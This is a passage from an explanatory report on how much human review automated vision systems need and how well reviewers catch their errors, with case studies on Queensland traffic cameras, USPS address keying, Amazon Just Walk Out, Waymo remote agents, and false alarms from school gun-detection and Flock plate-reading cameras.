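The threshold raises overall accuracy by more than five percentage points but lowers accuracy by nine points on photographs such as those of ducks in woods. The trees lead the software to classify the duck as a land bird with high confidence. When it classifies the duck correctly, the bird's shape has outweighed the background, but the conflict between them keeps the confidence score low. The threshold therefore removes 68% of the correct answers in this group but only 54% of the wrong ones.

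In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found that letting software decline more cases generally raised its average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining cases fell. The study tested five datasets, three of images and two of text, in which the software was less accurate for some groups because a misleading clue usually went with the right answer. In the chest X-ray dataset, the clue was a medical device.

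The study also examined when this happens in tasks with two possible answers. If a group's confidence scores, counted as negative for wrong answers, follow a bell-shaped curve, declining more cases improves accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and worsens it for one that starts below. When the study used a training method that gave the groups similar accuracy from the start, declining cases improved accuracy for every group. Letting a model decline cases is therefore a poor substitute for first improving its accuracy on the weak group.

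These results concern only the cases that the software decides. If people correct every photograph in the queue, the final error rate falls from 56% to 26% for birds in unusual places and from 4.2% to 0.9% for the others. The gap between the two rates shrinks from about 52 percentage points to 25, but their ratio rises from 13 to 29. If the operator discards the queue, the first group does not benefit, and 60% of its photographs get no answer.

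When an operator publishes only one coverage figure and one error rate, readers can't see how either differs between groups. Reporting both for each group requires group labels as well as labels for the correct answers, and often nobody has collected the group labels.

### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

Police and transport authorities often publish how many cases they review, but they seldom publish enough data to follow a case from camera to penalty. Queensland, Australia, is an exception. Its cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software checks the photos for drivers holding a phone and for drivers or front-seat passengers not wearing a seatbelt properly. *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, an article in the trade publication iTnews, identifies the supplier as Acusensus.

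The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024) describes the route an image takes. Software at the roadside flags images that may show an offence and sends them to the supplier, and the system deletes the rest. One of the supplier's staff checks each flagged image and deletes it if it shows no offence. The remaining images go to the Queensland Revenue Office, the state agency that issues the fines.

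The law requires an authorised officer to decide on each offence before a fine goes out. In practice, two people at the revenue office review every case, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). The software may therefore clear a driver on its own, but people must approve every fine, however high the confidence score.

The audit report also has the figures for 2024. The shares in the table are calculated from them.

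| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of previous stage | Share of all assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software assessments | 208.4 million | – | 100% |
| Reviewed by the supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5.1% | 0.066% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% | 0.055% |

The software's coverage, the share of assessments it cleared without human review, was 98.7%. About one assessment in 1,800 led to a fine. The share of vehicles fined must be higher, because one vehicle can count as several assessments when the software checks the same photograph for more than one offence.

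Even after the software had removed nearly everything, the supplier's staff rejected about 95% of what reached them. They made about 24 checks for every fine, and two more per case at the revenue office brought the total to about 26. The audit report doesn't include the time these checks took, but at an assumed ten seconds each, the supplier's checks alone would have taken 7,500 hours.

The 5% precision reflects a threshold that was deliberately set low. The Queensland Audit Office says the large number of reviews lets staff check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy is improving. Chow's reasoning supports this when a review takes little effort. If missing an offence is 50 times worse than having someone glance at a photograph, people should look at any image with more than a 2% chance of showing an offence.

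The revenue office issued fines in 83% of the cases it received, so about 23,000 cases ended without one. The supplier's reviewers may still have been right about those cases, because the office needs clear evidence as well as a probable offence. QCCL's *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences*, from the state's civil liberties council, quotes the department as saying that adjudicators issue no fine if glare, reflection or weather prevents them from clearly seeing an offence. The council replies that it has seen a number of images clearly affected by glare or reflection.

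The figure also does not show that the other 114,000 fines were correct. The total includes fines that were later withdrawn, and reviewers can make mistakes too.

### The offences nobody looked at

The audit report presents these four numbers as statistics on the programme's accuracy, but no figure in it shows how many drivers with a phone or a loose seatbelt the software missed in the roughly 205.7 million assessments that it did not pass to a person.

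Assuming every fine was correct and reviewers rejected no real offences, the software missed about 6,000 offences if it found 95% of them, and 114,000 if it found only half. The numbers of reviews and fines could be the same in both cases.

A worse system could produce more impressive figures. If the supplier raised the threshold so that its staff reviewed one million assessments instead of 2.7 million, and this discarded 10,000 real offences, the share of reviewed assessments passed on to the revenue office would rise from 5% to about 13%. The supplier, which runs the software and also employs the first reviewers, would need fewer staff and presumably save money. The only visible sign of the lost offences would be a fall in fines, which the department could easily mistake for better driving.

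In February 2025, Berkman, a member of the state parliament, asked the transport minister for the rates of false positives and false negatives in the accuracy tests supplied to the government (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice No. 81*, 2025). A false negative here is an offence that the software failed to flag. The minister gave neither rate and referred him to the Treasurer. Berkman asked the Treasurer the same question in April.

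The transport department audits the software every week. In Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), Guerrero, a director at the audit office, told a committee that these audits check whether the software's decisions are accurate and that the results are used to train it further. He didn't specify whether the audits include images the software discarded. If they cover only flagged images, the software can be trained on its false alarms but not on the offences it missed.

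As with the missed cracks on the production line, finding missed offences would take a large sample. If the software misses 6,000 offences a year, a random sample of 10,000 discarded assessments would contain about 0.3 of them on average. If it misses 114,000, the sample would contain between five and six. Such a sample could expose a very poor system but couldn't distinguish a good one from an excellent one. Auditors could find more misses by concentrating on images that scored just below the threshold, but they would then overlook offences that scored far below it.

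Sampling would also conflict with the privacy rules. The department's privacy assessment lists the quick deletion of images without an offence as one of the programme's main protections, and once the camera has deleted an image, nobody can check it. To collect 10,000 discarded assessments a year, the cameras would have to keep about one in every 20,000, and a person would have to view images of the inside of thousands of drivers' cars, when almost all of those drivers had done nothing wrong.

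## How much human work deployed systems have needed

In Queensland, people checked 1.3% of the traffic-camera software's assessments, but nobody has published how long the checks took or how many staff made them. The share of cases people handle, the time each case takes and the number of staff on duty are separate measures of human work, and people often confuse them. A system with few staff may still need a person for most of its cases, if there are few cases or each takes a second.

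Suppose $n$ cases arrive each hour, people handle a share $s$ of them, and each takes $t$ seconds. If staff spend a fraction $u$ of their shift on cases and the rest waiting or resting, then

$$\text{staff on duty} = \frac{n \times s \times t}{3600 \times u}$$

The power company in the earlier example had people reread 15% of 10,000 meter photographs a day at 30 seconds each, which took 12.5 hours. If the company grew to 50,000 photographs a day and improved its software so that people reread only 6% of them, the work would double to 25 hours a day, even though the share reread would fall by more than half.

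Staff can be kept busier when cases can wait. A letter can wait several minutes, so postal workers can work steadily through a queue of addresses that the machines couldn't read. A driverless car stopped in traffic needs help quickly, so the company running it has to keep some staff free at all times. Round-the-clock cover also requires more employees than are on duty at any one time, because filling one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs.

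### Unread addresses at the US Postal Service

The longest public record of such work comes from the US Postal Service (USPS). When its sorting equipment can't read an address, it sends a picture to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer types in the missing information. The sorting plant then prints a barcode on the letter so that machines can handle it from then on.

USPS opened its first remote encoding centre in Salt Lake City in 1994 and had 55 centres by 1997. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) puts the 1997 total at 19 billion images, while the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the Remote Encoding Center Network Consolidation Process* (2008) gives over 24 billion a year. Neither source explains the difference, so comparisons with 1997 are approximate.

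| Year | Centres | Images a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 19 billion | – |
| 1999 | 55 | – | 30,200 keyers |
| 2007 | 8 | – | 5,708 keyers |
| 2015 | 1 | 2 billion | over 1,600 employees |
| 2022 | 1 | 1.1 billion | about 870 keyers |
| 2024 | 1 | 0.84 billion | over 730 employees |

The figures for 1999 and 2007 come from the inspector general, and those for 2015 come from the Tribune. The 2022 row comes from The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' union magazine, which reported 3 million images a day. For 2024, USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* gives about 2.3 million a day. Since 2014, the only remaining centre has been in Salt Lake City.

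The number of images has therefore fallen by about 96% since 1997. Staff numbers have fallen by a similar proportion since 1999, but they are a rougher guide to the amount of work. Between 1999 and 2007 the number of keyers fell by 81%, while the network's costs fell by only 41%, from $406.9 million to $240.2 million. About 70% of employees were temporary, and the inspector general's chart counts keyers in December, the busiest month, so many of the 30,200 may have worked for only part of the year. (The audit calls the money "operating costs" in one place and "overhead" in another, which leaves it unclear whether wages are included.)

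The time per image has hardly changed in recent years. A keyer averaged 879 images an hour in 2022, or one every 4.1 seconds. USPS's *Key player*, an undated profile from when the centre had about 1,070 employees, gives around 900 an hour. The centre's manager told The Postal Record that the machines now read the easier mail, so the images left for keyers take slightly longer.

At 879 images an hour, typing 2.3 million images a day takes about 2,600 person-hours. That averages about 110 people at work at any moment, in a centre with more than 730 employees, though staffing is highest after noon and lowest at about 4 a.m. During the 2015 Christmas season, many keyers worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for almost a month.

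The share of mail that needs a person depends on the kind of mail. In 2015, computers could read 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages. CBS News' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting* reports that about 75,000 of the 3 million pieces passing through Salt Lake City's sorting plant each day, or 2.5%, need another look. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the mail the software handled alone includes any addresses it misread with confidence.

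### Better software or fewer handwritten letters

USPS attributes the fall in keying to better recognition software and a big decline in handwritten letters, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The best evidence on the software is a series of read rates in the trade magazine Mailing Systems Technology. In 1995, the postal service's new address-reading system read only 2% of the handwritten addresses it received. The rate rose to 23% after an upgrade in 1997, 52% in 1998 and 70% by 2000, and later reached 89%. The rate for printed addresses rose from 35% to 94%.

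The author, Tanton, was a vice president of Lockheed Martin, which supplied the system. The early rates also aren't quite comparable with the later ones. At first the system received only letters that another machine had failed to read. Later it received all the mail from collection boxes, including the easy addresses, which would have raised the rate even if the software had stayed the same.

Still, the rates give some idea of how much better software and the decline in handwriting could each reduce the work. With a hypothetical mix of 100 handwritten and 100 printed letters, the system would leave 163 addresses for people at the 1995 rates and only 17 at the later rates. If the number of handwritten letters then fell by 80%, it would leave about eight. The software would have removed about nine tenths of the original work, and the decline in handwriting about half of the rest.

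The timing of the closures also suggests that better software led to them, at least in the early years. USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* credits better recognition for the closure of 30 of the 55 centres in little more than two years. Five years later, with 12 centres left, USPS again gave recognition software as the reason. When the Wichita centre closed in 2013, its manager said USPS had set up the centres knowing that technology would eventually replace them.

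Better software removed more work than the fall in images suggests, because the centres took on new tasks. They began keying large envelopes in 2002 and parcels in 2004, and later change-of-address forms and customs declarations. In 2004, USPS reported that the new tasks were cancelling out the savings from better address reading.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. USPS says its machines could read fewer than half of addresses in the 1990s and can read about 99% now, so the unread share has fallen at least 50-fold. With the same mail and no new tasks, that would have cut 19 billion images to 380 million or fewer. The actual number in 2024 was about 840 million. Better reading is enough to explain the whole fall, with new tasks accounting for the images above 380 million. However, part of the improvement in the read rate must come from people sending fewer handwritten letters.

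The causes of the more recent fall are less clear. Machines already read 99% of letters in 2015, yet the number of images fell by more than half over the next nine years. Rounding can hide a large change, since a rise from 98.6% to 99.4% would more than halve the work. The Postal Record reports a drop from 4.7 million images a day to 3 million in a single year. People don't change their writing habits that fast, so a software upgrade is more likely, or perhaps a fall in parcels after the pandemic. Software probably explains most of the decline since 1997, but nobody has published the data needed to calculate its share.

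### Reviews at Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets people leave a shop without going through a checkout. Shoppers identify themselves at the entrance, for example with a bank card. Cameras and weight sensors track what they take from the shelves, and Amazon charges them after they leave. Amazon first used the system in its small Amazon Go convenience shops and extended it to its larger Amazon Fresh grocery shops in 2020.

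*Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, a newsletter article, summarises reports by the technology news site The Information. The site claimed that in mid-2022 Amazon's cashier-free checkout system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. Amazon had more than 1,000 remote employees who labelled training video and reviewed cases where the software failed. The figure of 700 comes from a single unnamed source, and no independent count has confirmed it.

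Even if the number is right, it is unclear how many purchases needed a person. Many people took it to mean 70%, but the 700 reviews could have come from far fewer purchases if staff reviewed several doubtful items in one shopper's basket and counted each separately.

Amazon (2024) called reports that Just Walk Out relied on people watching remotely "erroneous". It said its staff label shopping videos to improve the software and do not watch live video to produce receipts. This does not rule out people checking recordings, and the Amazon executive Dilip Kumar told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, that they do so for a very small percentage of receipts, particularly when the software's confidence is low. He refused to give the percentage.

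Kumar said the figure of 700 "sounds high" when asked about it. He said staff had labelled a significant portion of shopping trips while Amazon was developing the system for large shops, but not while the software was producing the receipts.

Labelling and review can involve the same employee watching the same video, but they affect running costs differently. Labels for retraining are partly an investment, and a company may need fewer of them once the software has improved. A review before a receipt goes out is part of the cost of that sale. If the 700 included labelled videos, it overstates how often the software needed help to charge a customer. Amazon could clarify this by publishing the two counts separately. It said the share of sales needing review had fallen since 2022, but gave neither the earlier share nor the later one.

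The size of the shop makes a large difference. Suppose the software is unsure about 3% of the items people pick up, independently of one another. A shopper who buys three items then has about a 9% chance of needing a review, and one who buys 40 has a 70% chance:

$$1 - 0.97^{3} \approx 0.09 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.97^{40} \approx 0.70$$

For only 5% of 40-item baskets to need a review, the software could be unsure about at most about one item in 800. For three-item baskets, the limit would be one item in 59. The same software could therefore come close to Amazon's target in a stadium kiosk and miss it badly in a grocery shop. These rates are invented, but the arithmetic makes a figure of 700 in large shops less surprising.

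In April 2024 Amazon announced that it was replacing Just Walk Out in its American Fresh shops with trolleys that have scanners and a screen. Kumar said that people on a big shopping trip wanted to see a running total. He also said the trolleys would always cost less, because their cost depends on the number of shoppers, whereas Just Walk Out needs equipment to cover the whole floor. An Amazon spokesman said that planned changes to the Fresh shops' layout and products would have required significant retraining of the software. None of them gave the cost of human review as a reason.

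In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all 72 of its Go and Fresh shops, most of them at the start of February (Nawrocki, 2026, *After Retail Closures, Amazon Pivots on Just Walk Out Technology*). The Just Walk Out system has still spread, mainly to places such as stadiums, airports and hospitals, where people buy a few things quickly. Amazon says the system now runs in more than 360 locations belonging to other companies, up from about 140 in April 2024, and in the breakrooms of more than 40 of its own warehouses (Retail Technology Innovation Hub, *Just Walk Out tech survives as Amazon calls time on Go*). This growth is evidence that the system is useful in small shops, but it doesn't show whether the software has become better at following a shopper with a full trolley.

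### What remote staff do for robotaxis

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, do more than recognise images, so their need for human help is an imperfect measure of how well computer vision works. Waymo's cars use radar and laser range-finding as well as cameras, and their software must also predict what other road users will do and plan a route. A car might correctly detect every cone around a roadworks site and still need help deciding whether it is allowed to drive around them.

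Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, described its remote staff in *Advice, not control* (2026). Agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends them a specific question, and its software can accept or reject the answer. A separate American team talks to emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions, which has little to do with whether the car recognised something.

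Other companies give remote staff more control. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Several companies said that their cars are often designed to enter a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't contact anyone in time.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, including the emergency team, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars drove more than four million miles in that time:

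$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000 \text{ miles}}{70 \times 168 \text{ hours}} \approx 340 \text{ miles per agent-hour}$$

Waymo also provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour a remote agent was on duty. Remote agents therefore spent at most about 106 seconds per ride on average, including time spent waiting for requests.

Waymo's cars drive about 340 miles for each hour an agent is on duty, but they could ask for help much more often than that, because an agent can handle many requests in an hour. If a request takes 30 seconds and agents are busy half the time, each agent handles 60 an hour, and the cars ask for help about every six miles. If a request takes two minutes and agents are busy a quarter of the time, each handles 7.5 an hour, and the cars ask about every 45 miles. Both sets of assumptions fit Waymo's staffing equally well.

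The number on duty can also understate the human work involved. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reported that Waymo employs only 70 remote agents. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock would take 11,760 hours of work a week, or at least 294 people working 40 hours each, before any allowance for holidays or sickness. The figure also leaves out Waymo's network of depots, where Jalopnik says about 70 workers per depot park, charge, repair and clean the cars. An ordinary taxi driver would do some of this work between fares.

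Markey, a Democrat who wants stricter rules for the industry, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their remote staff intervene. All seven refused to say. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Raw counts wouldn't settle that, because companies could define interventions differently, and a car set to request help at the slightest uncertainty may be safer than one that rarely requests it. But without any counts, outsiders can't check whether a company's cars need less help per mile as its software improves.

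### A school bus in Austin

One request for help is public in unusual detail because a school bus's cameras filmed what happened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the incident and its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

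The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

The car had stopped for the bus in the right place and sent a human the right question. The human gave the wrong answer, and the software accepted it, although Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice.

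Markey's office cites the case in its criticism of remote work, asking whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. The agent probably did hold one, since they worked in Michigan and Waymo's agents without American licences work overseas. A delay also seems an unlikely explanation, because Waymo reports a median delay of about 0.15 seconds each way for its American centres, though the connection could have been slower that morning.

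Remote staff can't account for the whole problem with school buses. Texas officials had already reported at least 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, described an earlier case in which a car stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and past its stop arm, but did not mention a remote agent. Waymo told Insurance Journal (2026) that the incidents had caused no collisions and that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

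The update doesn't seem to have been enough. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it was in place.

### Comparing the three records

The table shows what each organisation has disclosed about its human work. The number of postal keyers working at once is the estimate calculated above.

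| System | Cases that need a person | Time per case | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS address reading | About 1% of letters; 2.5% of all mail at one plant | About 4 seconds | Over 730 employed; about 110 at work at once |
| Just Walk Out | Claimed 700 reviews per 1,000 sales in 2022; current share undisclosed | Undisclosed | Over 1,000 in 2022, including labellers |
| Waymo | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 70 on duty |

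Of these systems, the one at USPS is the only one where the human work clearly shrank while the task stayed hard. People can still write an address however they like, and the centre has taken on more kinds of mail. Canada Post restricted the task instead. The centre's manager told The Postal Record that after Canada Post representatives visited Salt Lake City, Canada Post decided to require customers to print their addresses. This shifts some of the work to customers, and staff counts don't include the time they spend printing.

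Amazon also moved to small shops, which have fewer products and shorter visits and so would need fewer reviews per sale even if the software hadn't improved. The claimed rate of 700 therefore can't be the starting point for a trend unless Amazon publishes a current figure for shops of a similar size.

Waymo has mostly expanded into more cities, but it too has had to restrict where its cars drive. In November 2026, California barred them from the state's freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this put the fleet back mainly on local roads. Any resulting fall in requests for help would not show that the software has improved. A growing fleet also doesn't show that each agent now supports more cars. Jalopnik put the fleet at more than 3,800 in September 2026, but Waymo's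 figure of 70 agents dates from February, and the company may have hired more since.

The postal record is easier to check partly because USPS is a public body with its own inspector general, who could examine its staffing and costs. Amazon and Waymo choose which numbers to release. Outsiders could usefully check Waymo's record if it also released the number of requests per thousand miles, broken down by reason, and the average time an agent spends on each request. They could then work out how busy the 70 agents are and whether an agent has more than a few seconds to look at a school bus.

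## How well people catch the machine's mistakes

Staff numbers and review rates measure how much checking people do, but not how often they are right. A remote agent can be on duty, answer promptly and still tell a car that a stopped school bus has no active signals. In the simplest model of human review,

$$\text{wrong actions} = F \times m$$

where $F$ is the number of false alarms and $m$ is the share of them that reviewers let through. At its lower threshold, the invented crack detector raises 180 false alarms. If the reviewer lets 5% of them through, the factory scraps nine sound parts.

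Reviewers can also dismiss real alerts. The detector finds 90 of the 100 cracked parts. A reviewer who dismisses 10% of the real alerts sends nine cracked parts back to the line, and recall drops from 90% to 81%.

### When people and software fail on the same images

$m$ has to be measured on the software's own false alarms, because they aren't a random sample of sound parts. Suppose the factory's reviewer calls 2% of randomly chosen sound parts cracked. At that rate, she would wrongly confirm about four of the 180 false alarms. But if 150 of them show specks of dirt, and she confirms 2% of those, while 30 show scratches that look just like cracks, and she confirms 60% of those, she wrongly confirms 21.

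A second reviewer helps less than the average error rate suggests. The first reviewer approves 21 of 180 false alarms, or 11.7%. If a second reviewer had the same error rate and made mistakes independently, both would approve the same two or three false alarms. If the second reviewer found the scratches as confusing as the first did, both would approve about 11, nearly all of them scratches.

Face recognition mistakes tend to be hard for people to catch because the software picks out people who look alike. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which people looked for a target face in lists of similar faces that software had selected from a passport database. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners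 did better than both groups by 20 percentage points. Choosing from a list is harder than checking one alert, but the result suggests that practice alone may not make someone a good reviewer.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People find it hard to watch for something that rarely happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that. Professionals have the same difficulty with real footage. Fiona Donald and colleagues (2015) found that the attention of 42 CCTV operators lapsed over time during a 90-minute surveillance task.

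An alert shows the reviewer when and where to look, so loss of attention probably matters less for someone who gets a few alerts a day than for someone who watches live video or works through a long queue.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

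Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's normal screening work over several months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same images as a set in which half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

The prevalence of real targets among the alerts a person reviews equals the software's precision. For the first reviewers of Queensland's traffic photographs, it was about 5%, far higher than among all vehicles but still low. Wolfe and colleagues found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors* (2007) that when targets are rare, people more readily answer "nothing there" but are no worse at telling targets from other objects. A reviewer who almost never sees a real target may therefore correctly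 reject more false alarms but also dismiss more real alerts.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence, can lead people to miss a problem or to report one that isn't there. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main test.

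| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never graded the mammograms without a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how many errors the wrong suggestions caused. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Can Incorrect Artificial Intelligence (AI) Results Impact Radiologists?* Six radiologists decided which of 90 chest X-rays needed a follow-up scan, with and without answers from a supposed AI. On the X-rays that it wrongly called clear, they missed 33.0% of the problems when they saw its answer and 2.7% when they didn't. There were only four such X-rays, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

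Experience may not protect people as well as the table suggests. *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 140 radiologists and found that years of experience didn't reliably predict whom the software would help. Wrong answers from the software made the radiologists less accurate overall.

People can also trust software too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), another analysis of radiologists reading chest X-rays, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the software's answers too little weight compared with their own judgement. The radiologists also treated those answers as independent evidence, although they and the software had often used the same features of the image. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the software could therefore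 make some of them less accurate.

Frequent false alarms can also lead people to respond less often or more slowly, which researchers call alarm fatigue. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a main task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms. Ignoring an alarm in a laboratory has no serious consequences, but Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had received more alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours. Being busy may explain part of the delay.

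Weapons scanners in some schools produce many false alarms. In Baltimore, 27 city high schools use walk-through scanners. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of 14,000 daily entries trigger an alert, nearly all for items like laptops and drink cans. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or 156 per school each morning. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun the next. These counts don't include any weapons that the scanners or staff missed.

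### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

The school district in neighbouring Baltimore County uses cameras instead. In 2023 it introduced Omnilert, software that searches video for guns. Under the rules in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff at the district's safety office review each alert and either validate it, which means notifying the police, or cancel it. Other staff receive the alerts only for information.

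On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged a 16-year-old student holding a bag of crisps as he sat with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert's staff looked at the image first and forwarded it within seconds, according to the company's statement in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*. The district gives the following timeline.

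| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to the district |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

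WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that police approached with guns drawn, and that body-camera footage shows them handcuffing and searching the students. They found no weapon. CBS News reports that the cancellation came after the search, which contradicts the district's timeline.

The reviewers in the safety office correctly rejected the alert within two minutes, but the process failed because the original alert was still on the principal's phone. The case would count as a success under the simple model, in which a false alarm ends when a reviewer rejects it.

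Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. The Baltimore Banner reports that the alert went to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the message cancelling the alert. The principal said they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police.

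Training was also weak. The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records, so investigators couldn't confirm this. They recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same form. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained administrators and police.

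The inspector general said the software perceived a threat because of the position, angle and movement of the student's hand, but Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use race. The student, who is Black, and his family dispute this. A system that isn't given students' race can still make more mistakes with one racial group, so comparing false-alarm rates across races would be a stronger test. The family has also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software can't answer.

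Fewer than 1% of the district's alerts since 2023 have required contacting the police, according to the inspector general. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reported this as 99% of alerts being false. The false share may be close to that, but some alerts that didn't require the police may have been correct, because staff might not call about a toy gun or an officer's own weapon. Serious alerts are about as rare for the safety office as targets were for Wolfe's volunteers when they missed 30% of them. The office's staff may miss far fewer, because checking a marked object in one image is easier than searching a cluttered one, but nobody has published their miss rate.

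Four students sued in November 2026, and no court has ruled on their claims. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that their complaint alleges the software gave the alert a confidence score of 90%. The complaint also alleges that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer more than ten minutes after the cancellation, and that the two exchanged joking messages afterwards. According to WMAR-2 News, the suit says the responding officers had the picture but didn't review it before drawing their guns. If that is true, people missed a second chance to catch the mistake.

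The students want the court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. Omnilert has apologised to the students and says a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. The district told TMZ that it still uses the software in all its schools (TMZ, 2026, *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*).

### A missing number in Plymouth

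On 28 June 2026, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a shop in Plymouth, Minnesota, after Flock's cameras flagged its number plate as stolen. The driver, Joel Feder, was a motoring journalist testing the car. A bad entry in the police database, a misread plate, and a failure to check the alert could each have contributed to the stop.

According to the police report that Feder quotes in The Drive's *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, the manufacturer lost a New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, during a photo shoot in Los Angeles and reported the loss. Someone then entered the plate in the national crime database as 34DTM. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM, with the "10" in much smaller characters. Plymouth's police chief confirmed in CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen* that the entry was incomplete.

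It is less clear whether the camera misread the plate. FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* reports that the system read it as 34 DTM, and Feder also believes the software failed to register the small digits. But Flock says the system worked correctly, according to Hughes (2026) in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*. If the cameras were matching partial plates, as the account quoted by Schneier suggests, a perfect reading would not have prevented the alert.

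Correcting the entry would have helped far more than improving the camera. An officer told Feder that Flock cameras were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. Police in Nebraska stopped another journalist in one of the manufacturer's cars for 90 minutes, as he recounts in Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026).

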